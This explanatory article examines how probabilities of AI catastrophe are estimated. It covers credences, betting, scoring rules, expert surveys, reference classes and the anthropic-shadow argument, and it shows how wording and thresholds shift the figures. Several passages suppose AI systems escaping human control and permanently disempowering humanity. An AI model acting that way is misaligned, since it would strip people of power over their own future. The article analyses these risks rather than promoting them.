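# Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and whether the methods understate it

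## What a probability of AI catastrophe means

An AI catastrophe is an event caused by artificial intelligence in which more than 10% of people die within five years. Many writers use a narrower definition, such as human extinction, or a broader one, such as a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. Company researchers, philosophers, economists and professional forecasters have estimated the probability of these outcomes, often called "p(doom)", at anywhere from far below 1% to above 90%. No such event has happened, so nobody can calculate the probability by counting past cases. People still use the estimates to argue about how fast AI should advance and who should control it, so it matters how the estimates are made and whether the usual methods bias them in one direction.

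The figures reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, after about three years in AI research there and at its rival OpenAI. He accused the firms on X of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) puts the post's views at more than 150 million. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment team (which works on making AI systems pursue what people intend), publicly backed Coxon. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a hostile critic, quotes Hubinger's reply in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. In it, Hubinger said he believed AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for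 aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI agreed, and a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a doom loop.

Much of the criticism was aimed at the number itself. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called it "a hunch with a percent sign" and contrasted it with the chance of rain, which is based on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on a century of safety data. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a percentage from a head of alignment science leads lay readers to assume expertise and evidence that do not exist. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, has himself offered 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess"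 (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The argument was still going in late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) attacked forecasts of extinction at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a response to the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

No one in this debate claims to have measured the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Gold even grants that subjective probabilities can help people compare and revise their beliefs. They disagree about what an unmeasured probability can mean, and how much authority it gets from the expert who states it.

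### Credences and bets

A probability of AI catastrophe is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. A credence depends on what the person knows, so two people can hold different credences in the same claim without either having made a mistake. In another essay Pinker points out that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability for a single event is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He says this to play down such estimates, but it is also a fair definition, and it fits familiar ones such as a lawyer's 70% chance of winning a particular case. Tomorrow's rain is a single event too, but the weather service has thousands of similar days to learn from, while a forecaster of AI extinction has none. Shendruk's contrast is therefore about how much evidence supports a credence.

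A credence is more than a feeling because it commits its holder to something. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti tied credences to betting. If a ticket pays $100 when a claim turns out true and nothing when it turns out false, someone whose credence in the claim is 10% should think $10 a fair price, and should be willing to buy the ticket for a little less or sell it for a little more. Pinker uses the same idea to convey the size of Alexander's figure, noting that it is higher than the chance a betting market gives Marco Rubio of winning the 2028 Republican nomination.

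Bets also show why credences have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a person gives 10% to "AI kills everyone by 2036" and 8% to "AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2036". The first event can't happen without the second, so the second probability can't be lower. If a ticket pays $100 when its event happens, this person should be willing to buy a ticket on the first event for $10 and sell one on the second for $8. If AI kills everyone, the two payouts cancel, and if nothing happens, neither ticket pays, so they lose $2 either way. If AI kills a fifth of humanity, they lose another $100. They lose money whatever happens, and an outsider can work this out without knowing anything about AI.

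It is hard to bet on extinction because anyone who bets that it will happen cannot collect if they win. The doubter can instead pay the believer $100 now, and the believer repays it with a premium if people are still around at the deadline. Ignoring ordinary interest, a believer at 10% breaks even by repaying $100 ÷ 0.9, or about $111. Over ten years that premium is roughly 1.06% a year, which is easily lost in the difference between two banks' loan terms. A believer at 90% should agree to repay $1,000. Such bets are useful for challenging someone who claims a very high credence but refuses the terms, but they can barely separate 10% from 1%. A thought experiment works better for credences in that range. The person imagines an urn of 100 balls, ten of them red, and judges whether drawing a red ball is more likely than the catastrophe. If the two seem equally likely, the person's credence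 is 10%. If the red ball seems more likely, the person imagines removing red balls until the answer changes.

A bet also needs terms, and others changed the terms of Hubinger's claim when they repeated it. He wrote "more than 10%", which someone who estimates 11% and someone who estimates 90% could both accept. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gave the figure as 10%, and the summary under it added a proviso about missing safeguards that the post Newport quotes does not contain. Shendruk quoted the post correctly but then restated its deadline as 2030. A person could sensibly take one of these bets and refuse another.

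### Probability, odds and "1 in X"

Writers switch between stating a credence as a probability p, as odds, and as "1 in X". The odds are p divided by the probability that the event does not happen, or p ÷ (1 − p). Converting back, p = odds ÷ (1 + odds). The X in "1 in X" is 1 ÷ p.

| Probability | Odds as a number | Odds in betting terms | "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 999 to 1 against | 1 in 1,000 |
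| 1% | 0.0101 | 99 to 1 against | 1 in 100 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 9 to 1 against | 1 in 10 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 4 to 1 against | 1 in 5 |
| 33.3% | 0.5 | 2 to 1 against | 1 in 3 |
| 50% | 1 | evens | 1 in 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 9 to 1 on | 1 in 1.11 |

People often misread "1 in 10" as "10 to 1 against". The correct odds are 9 to 1 against, because odds compare the one case in which the event happens with the nine in which it doesn't. The difference between probability and odds hardly matters when the probability is small, but it does when the probability is large. For example, 90% and 99% look close as percentages, but their odds are 9 to 1 and 99 to 1 in favor.

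Odds are useful here because new evidence multiplies them. If a finding is five times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a world that is not, the odds go up fivefold, whatever they were before. Someone who started at 1% (odds of 1 to 99) moves to 5 to 99, or 4.8%. Someone who started at 10% (1 to 9) moves to 5 to 9, or about 36%. Both have responded correctly to the same finding, yet the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 31. A widening gap between two forecasters therefore doesn't prove that one of them has misinterpreted the evidence.

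### Scoring rules and calibration

Bets reward people for stating their real credence, and a scoring rule does the same without money. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The forecaster states a probability p, and the score is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone whose real credence is 10% and who reports 10% expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If they report 1% to sound sober, they expect 0.098, and if they report 30% to get attention, they expect 0.13. Reporting the real credence gives the best expected score at every level of credence, and statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

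Near zero, however, the Brier score barely penalizes understatement. A forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1% is understating the risk tenfold, but the expected penalty is only 0.000081 of a point. A logarithmic rule penalizes this more heavily, using the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the event occurs, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%, and it grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. A contest's choice of rule therefore affects how much reason forecasters have to distinguish carefully between a small probability and a very small one.

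Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they call 10% likely will occur. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. Good forecasting also takes more than calibration. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help people decide which days to carry an umbrella. When the probabilities are small, checking calibration takes many questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 unrelated events and none of them happens. The chance of that is 37% if 1% was right and 90% if the true frequency was 0.1%, so the result only weakly favors the lower figure.

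### Two senses of complacency

Calling someone complacent about AI can be a criticism of their belief, meaning that they give catastrophe a lower probability than the evidence supports. It can also be a criticism of their conduct, if they use their estimate, right or wrong, as a reason to do less than it warrants. Someone who has studied the evidence carefully and correctly settled on 1% is not complacent in belief. But they may well be complacent in conduct if they then decide that a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe is as good as certainty and stop thinking about the risk.

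The mathematician Timothy Gowers illustrates why small probabilities matter. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of everyone alive. The calculation assumes they can achieve that cut. He also admits that part of him had resisted thinking about the question, for fear of moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Such reluctance could also make people complacent in what they believe, since never arriving at a high estimate is one way to avoid the duties that come with it.

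People who assign a high probability to catastrophe can still act complacently. Newport is angry at people who say they may be building something lethal and then, as he reads them, declare no interest in stopping. The posts he quotes contain no such declaration, and Hubinger's includes the claim that Anthropic "is trying its best", but the accusation is coherent, and a higher stated probability makes it more serious. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 10% can serve inside a lab as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outside it almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

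A credence can also be higher than the evidence supports, and a number can also draw more attention than it deserves. The economist Tim Harford makes the second complaint in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), where he lists nuclear war, pandemics and climate change among the dangers that talk of AI doom draws attention away from. Some critics go further and hold that such probabilities should not guide policy at all. That is a claim about how to act, and it could be true even if the probabilities were unbiased.

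### Why nobody can measure the bias directly

Harford describes how Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work made forecasting testable, dealt with vague experts by tying their forecasts to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. For a forecast that all humans will die, Harford calls waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic", since nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true.

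Survival would not settle much either. If AI has caused no mass deaths by 2036, a forecaster who gave a 10% chance of catastrophe will have assigned that outcome a probability of 0.9, and one who gave a 0.1% chance will have assigned it 0.999. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should then favor the lower one by only about 53 to 47. A catastrophe that left survivors would count a hundred to one in favor of the higher forecast. Survival would be strong evidence only against extreme forecasts with near deadlines, such as a 99% chance of catastrophe by 2036. Adding forecasters would not help, because checking calibration requires many separate events, and a thousand people who all say 10% about the same decade share a single outcome.

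The remaining evidence is indirect and comes in four kinds. One is coherence, meaning whether a person's answers together obey the laws of probability. The answers about the two tickets above did not. We can tell that incoherent answers include a mistake without knowing the truth about AI, but we can't tell which answer is wrong, and even perfectly coherent beliefs can be far off.

A person's stated probability should be the same whether the question asks for a percentage or a "1 in X" figure. If the two answers differ tenfold, the format has distorted at least one of them.

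Another way to judge forecasters is by their record on related questions that have already resolved, such as how fast AI would improve or how much damage it would do on a smaller scale. Tetlock is now involved in a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Harford thinks the smaller losses are useful to forecast because people can observe them, and they might reveal something about the larger ones. Human experts might do poorly on this test. Shendruk quotes researchers who surveyed thousands of AI scientists and saw signs that "these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions we ask". But inaccurate forecasters can guess too high as easily as too low, and someone who misjudges next year's AI systems may not misjudge the risk of extinction in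 the same direction.

The last kind of evidence is how well the same methods have worked in other fields. Engineers and risk analysts have used expert panels and step-by-step models to estimate the risk of hazards such as reactor accidents, which have happened often enough to compare with the predictions. If a method underestimated the risk there, we have reason to suspect it also underestimates the risk from AI, unless the cause was specific to reactors.

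## Stating the event, the deadline and the conditions

In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom). Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quotes him as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well", which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited that interview for a 25% chance of "human extinction within the next few decades" and contrasted it with an expert estimate of 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. The reading is understandable, since Axios had explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. But in his answer Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor a date, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between 25% and 2% is real disagreement.

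Amodei had earlier given a 10% to 25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", counting both failures of the AI itself and harm that people, organizations and states might do with it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists this figure among estimates of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, though it notes that the figure includes intentional misuse.

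A forecaster needs to specify the event and the deadline. Harford gives the example of a pundit who issues an authoritative-sounding warning that Ruritania may soon face a currency crisis, without specifying what counts as a crisis or how soon it might happen. For AI, the forecaster also needs to specify what counts as caused by AI and whether the estimate allows for people acting to reduce the danger. People may still disagree once the question is clear. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people estimated the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The group who were already concerned gave 20% and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Such disagreements are hard to identify when the estimates answer different questions.

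### How much harm counts

The 2% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the institute surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Members of the public answer the same questions, and so do superforecasters, people with a top record on short-term questions whose answers are known. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, respondents estimated the probability of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert estimate was 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

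The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, while superforecasters gave it 70% and the public 35%. In the same month, the same experts gave the larger disaster a 2% chance by the same deadline, so the headline figure depends on which event is chosen.

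*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look far more alarming. From September to November 2025, 272 AI experts took part in a three-round Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 that included false information and the concentration of power. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the next five years. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts gave an average probability of at least 10% that catastrophic harm would occur if organizations and governments carried on as they are. AI with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, at 21.5%.

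That is about seventy times the panel's 0.3% by 2030, and it covers only one of the 24 risks. Much of the gap comes from how the study defines "catastrophic". In the severity table on MIT FutureTech's page for the study, harm reaches the top level if it kills more than a million people, costs $100 billion, or leads to a total surveillance state or global democratic collapse. That death toll is around an eight-hundredth of the panel's threshold. Experts were instructed to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

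The money threshold of $100 billion matters most, because ordinary losses already come close to it. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, or about $105 billion over five years at that rate. Only some of that crime involves AI, but the Delphi question covered the harm from a risk over five years and didn't require a single big event. Saeri and colleagues had already raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some risks were doing more damage than that every year. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths also implies a value of $100,000 per death. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, the AI forecasting project Harford described, equates $220 billion with 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. At that rate, the Delphi threshold would have been $2.2 trillion.

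The panel's question about the smaller disaster allows a rough check, because it also uses $100 billion. The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which is similar to the Delphi figures, so most of the seventyfold gap disappears when the thresholds are similar. Some of it probably remains, because the panel's 16% covers every kind of AI disaster and starts at 50 deaths, and should therefore be well above the Delphi figure for any single risk. Surveillance and lost democracy may explain part of the remainder. The choice of experts may also contribute, since Saeri and colleagues think that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers. Saeri and colleagues also report means, which a few very high answers can pull up.

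The 18 risks overlap, so their separate chances don't add up to near-certainty either. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI would fit under both "weapons" and "dangerous capabilities". If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn that they never estimated the combined chance.

News reports left out most of this. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous weapons capabilities or doing harm that might kill millions, and mentioned only further down that $100 billion in losses would also count. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) said that one in five scientists thought AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which mistakes a probability for a share of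 the experts.

Definitions of catastrophe also can't always be ranked from narrow to wide. If AI permanently took power away from humanity without killing many people, that would be an existential catastrophe but would fall outside the panel's definition. A pandemic made with AI that killed a billion people would meet the panel's definition, but it wouldn't be existential if the survivors could rebuild. Someone can therefore give a probability of 10% to existential catastrophe and 5% to the panel's event without contradicting themselves.

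### What counts as caused by AI

The research group AI Impacts has tested how much the description of the cause affects researchers' estimates. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The organizers randomly assigned people to different versions of a question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One group estimated the chance of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

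Respondents gave the second question the higher probability, even though it describes a narrower event and so can't be more likely. If people lose control of advanced AI and it destroys them, then AI advances have caused the disaster. But AI advances could also cause one without any loss of control, for instance if a state used obedient AI to wipe out its enemies and everyone else. Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves, but random assignment should have produced two groups with similar views.

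The medians probably exaggerate the effect, because people tend to give round numbers and a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. But with 1,321 people in one group and 661 in the other, chance alone would rarely produce even that difference, and the 2022 survey found the same two medians. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. When one survey reports twice the risk of another, it's worth comparing the questions before concluding that the respondents differ.

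AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the 5% figure refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, and some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. It would therefore also be wrong to say that these researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%.

Members of the expert panel disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. Those who gave high shares wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Suppose a government launches nuclear weapons because AI software misread a radar signal. One forecaster will call that an AI catastrophe and another will call it a nuclear war,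 so their AI figures will differ even if they agree on how likely the war is. Neither the panel's phrase "directly caused by AI" nor the Outlook's "proximate cause" settles how to classify such a case.

### Converting between deadlines

Converting estimates with different deadlines into yearly risks makes them comparable. If the risk is the same every year, h, then the chance of getting through T years without a catastrophe is (1 − h)^T. The chance of a catastrophe within that time is P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, so h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

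The panel's estimate was 5% by 2100. The experts answered in mid-2026, 74.5 years before the end of 2100, so a constant yearly risk would be h = 1 − 0.95^(1/74.5), or about 0.07%. That gives 0.3% over the 4.5 years to the end of 2030 and 1.7% over the 24.5 years to the end of 2050, close to the panel's own answers of 0.3% and 2%. A politician who quotes 0.3% and an activist who quotes 5% could therefore be describing the same yearly risk, even though they may sound as if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

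Dividing 5% by 74.5 gives almost the same answer because the probability is small, but this shortcut fails for larger probabilities. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade means at least 1.05% a year. Multiplying that by 74.5 gives 78% by 2100, whereas the formula gives 54%, because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then. His yearly estimate, which is for the death of all humans, is at least fifteen times the panel's.

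The panel also answered for two scenarios: slow progress, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 in the slow scenario, and at 1%, 5% and 10% in the rapid one. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. The Outlook's four AI models gave median forecasts of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The table converts these forecasts and the panel's answers into average yearly risks.

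| Average risk per year | 2026 to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, no scenario | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Expert panel, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Expert panel, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| AI Risk Outlook | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |

The first row is nearly flat, with 2028 about as dangerous as 2078, which is strange for a technology that changes this fast. It could be right if safeguards improve as quickly as AI becomes more powerful. Alternatively, forecasters may expect the danger to be concentrated in a few years around the time AI overtakes people, without knowing when that will be. Averaging over the possible dates would then produce a nearly flat row, even though the risk in each possible future has a peak.

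If the whole 5% risk fell in the ten years from 2027 to 2036, the yearly risk would be 0.51%, and the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2030 would be about 2%, nearly seven times the panel's figure. If the experts expect powerful AI later than it arrives, their estimate for 2030 could be much too low even if their estimate for 2100 is right.

The constant-risk formula can also overstate near-term risk. Applied to the Outlook's 12.3% by 2100, it gives about 0.18% for the next 12 months, but the models' forecast for that period was 0.01%. The formula is therefore a poor way to estimate next year's risk from a long-range figure alone, unless there is reason to think the risk is steady.

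AI Impacts gave a third group of researchers the "future AI advances" question with the words "within the next 100 years" added. The median was again 5%, and the mean was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% without a deadline. The researchers may think nearly all the danger falls within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

Reading a row of medians as one person's view can also mislead. Suppose Anna gives 5% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, Ben gives 0% and 6%, and Carla gives 1% and 1%. The medians are 1% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which suggests that most of the risk comes after 2050, but Anna and Carla both see no added risk after that date. The near-flat line in the table could be an artifact of this kind, and only the individual answers would show whether it is. For AI's share of the total risk, the institute did work out each person's ratio before taking the median.

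### Whether the estimate includes a response

Some of the panel's forecasters doubted that an AI disaster would ever reach 10% of the world's population, because they expected warning events to trigger protective rules first. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. (On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release because the models were already out.) The panel's forecast of 5% by 2100 therefore takes into account whatever people might do to prevent a disaster.

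Other estimates are conditional on people doing little to reduce the risk. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei warned in January of civilization-level damage "absent smart, speedy intervention". Saeri and colleagues asked experts for both kinds of estimate. Their 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is for "business as usual", with existing practices but no additional measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure fell to 12%, and the figure for reckless competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described those efforts only briefly, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

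*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) put the AI Impacts question about "future AI advances" to the audience of a Harvard talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but told them to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Even before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people tracked was in the 40% to 60% bracket, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. Kestin and Soares think the added assumption may have raised the answers. But the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on that book, and they picked from brackets instead of writing a number, so it isn't possible to say how much the assumption contributed.

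An estimate that allows for how people will probably respond to a risk can falsely reassure the people who are supposed to respond. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 21% if governments do nothing more and 1% if they act well, and a forecaster is 80% sure that they will act well. Her estimate is 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%. This is a valid forecast, but it is low because she expects governments to act. If a minister reads it, decides that 5% is tolerable and drops the planned safety rules, the relevant figure becomes 21%.

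Her 5% already allows for society's response, so marking it down further on the grounds that society always reacts to danger in time counts that response twice. The opposite mistake is to quote a business-as-usual figure as a forecast, which exaggerates the risk unless governments and companies do carry on as before. To decide whether to act, the minister needs both the 21% and the 1%, and can't work out either from the 5% alone.

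## Starting from past events and test results

Once forecasters have defined what they are estimating, they need a number to start from. The standard advice, which superforecasters take seriously, is to start with a base rate and adjust it for whatever is unusual about the present case. A base rate is how often such an event has happened in comparable past cases, which together are called the reference class. Car insurers use this method when they price a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. The forecaster has to choose which cases belong in the reference class.

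The choice of which past events to count sometimes hardly matters. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay against using extinction forecasts in government, suggests that estimates of car-accident risk might vary by 20% between data sets, which is good enough for an insurer. The choice is harder in politics. The essay quotes Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each of these categories has its own base rate.

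The essay argues that no usable reference class exists for AI extinction. People still propose candidates, and the resulting starting figures can differ by a factor of more than 2,000.

### Three reference classes

Mammal species typically last about a million years, which suggests a yearly extinction risk of around one in a million, or 0.007% by 2100. But most of those species died out from natural causes, and people are now driving species extinct at tens to hundreds of times the natural rate. At a hundred times the natural rate, the risk by 2100 would be 0.7%. Both estimates are based on species extinctions, and the hundredfold difference between them doesn't come from any new information about AI.

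A forecaster who thinks of AI as a dangerous technology will look at nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens instead. No technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, so a simple count gives zero, but there are near misses to count. *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018) describes how one analyst used the record of nuclear near misses to estimate the chance of another crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. It also cites an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the yearly probability of accidental nuclear war between the US and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. The upper bound is 7,000 times the lower one, even after decades of experience with a closely studied technology. Over ten years, the range becomes 0.01% to 52%.

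The most alarming class consists of encounters between less capable groups and more capable ones. When *Homo sapiens* spread out of Africa, at least three other kinds of human were living in Europe and Asia: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans and a small-bodied species on the Indonesian island of Flores. All three are gone, although researchers still argue about why, and many people today carry some Neanderthal or Denisovan DNA. Encounters between human societies had more varied outcomes. The population of the Americas collapsed after 1492, and disease was a major cause, while Japan kept its independence after American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s.

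This reference class applies only if AI systems become more capable than people and also act as a group with aims of their own. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance that both conditions hold, and an 80% chance of disaster if they do, should start from 16%. The comparison is also imperfect because people build and train AI systems, whereas Neanderthals did not build or train the first *Homo sapiens*.

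So species extinctions lower the estimate and unequal encounters raise it, while dangerous technologies lower it if the forecaster counts only catastrophes and raise it if near misses count too. The essay's objection is that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. That seems right, and it is a problem for forecasters who use base rates. Someone who starts at 0.007% and ends at 5% has multiplied the starting figure by about 700, so nearly all of the answer comes from the adjustments. The starting figure can still bias the estimate, because people tend to adjust too little from the first number they see. By trying several reference classes, a forecaster can at least see how much the final figure depends on the choice of class.

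### What "no catastrophe so far" shows

The simplest reference class is AI's own record. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and there has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since. A raw count gives a yearly rate of 0 out of 4, but four years is too short a record to show that the risk is zero.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way around this in the 18th century. Under his rule of succession, if an event has happened s times in n trials, the probability that it happens next time is (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Four clean years therefore give 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%, for the fifth. (For the three extinct kinds of human, the rule turns 3 out of 3 into 4 ÷ 5, which is where the 80% above came from.)

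Most of the one-in-six figure comes from Laplace's assumption that, before the first trial, every rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely. That makes a yearly risk near 90% as plausible as one near 1%. On the same assumption, the chance that n years without a catastrophe will be followed by m more is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). With four such years so far, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for the 74 years from 2027 to 2100 is 5 ÷ 79, or about 6%. That means a 94% chance of catastrophe by 2100, far more than four uneventful years can justify.

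The result also depends on the starting year. Counting from 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, gives 70 years without a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe in the next year is then 1 in 72, a twelfth of the earlier answer.

An upper bound avoids Laplace's assumption. Let h be the yearly rate at which four clean years would still happen 5% of the time. Then (1 − h)⁴ = 0.05, so h is about 53%. By this standard, the four-year record rules out only yearly rates above 53%. The bound does not estimate the actual rate or make 53% likely.

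Four years without a catastrophe barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, just as survival to 2036 would barely help distinguish a 10% forecast from a 0.1% one. If both yearly risks seemed equally credible beforehand, the odds move only to about 51–49 in favor of the lower one. Even that shift is too large if the danger comes only from systems more powerful than any yet built, because there would then have been no catastrophe so far however dangerous those systems turned out to be. Skeptics who cite the quiet years to lower the estimate and pessimists who cite the one-in-six figure to raise it are both relying on little evidence.

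### Whether survivors' records understate the risk

Counting years without a catastrophe is also misleading because nobody would be here to count them if a catastrophe had killed everyone. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that are incompatible with the existence of observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that no one could look back on. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They wrote that if intelligent life takes at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long isn't enough to reject, even with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the average cosmic neighborhood is sterilized every thousand years, because any observers would find themselves in a place that happened to survive. They instead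 estimated an upper limit on the frequency of such events from the dates at which habitable planets form.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a toy model. In a simple numerical version, 1,000 planets each have a 10% chance of a supervolcanic eruption per generation, and half of all eruptions kill everyone. After one generation, 900 planets have had no eruption, 50 have survived one and 50 are dead. Only 50 of the 950 planets with survivors have a record of an eruption, so the rate estimated from the survivors' records is 5.3%, about half the true rate.

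Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but argues that it leaves out part of the evidence. Survivors also know that they have survived, and long survival is more likely where eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel, so a long record remains a fair guide to the true rate.

To see how, suppose a planet has survived 100 generations with five eruptions, none of them fatal, and its scientists are comparing eruption rates of 5% and 10% per generation. Again, half of all eruptions are fatal. The chance of surviving 100 generations is 8.0% at the lower rate and 0.6% at the higher one, which favors the lower rate by 13.4 to 1. But among planets that survive that long, five eruptions are 2.5 times as likely at the higher rate. Dividing 13.4 by 2.5 gives about 5.3 to 1 in favor of the lower rate. A scientist who ignored survival and treated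 the eruptions like five heads in 100 coin tosses would get exactly the same ratio.

An earlier forum post, *against anthropic shadow*, reached the same conclusion by imagining a planet whose sky is more likely to be blue when catastrophes are rare. If its inhabitants correct their records for the blue sky, they must also count the blue sky as evidence that catastrophes are rare, and the two adjustments cancel out. The author called the conclusion extremely uncertain.

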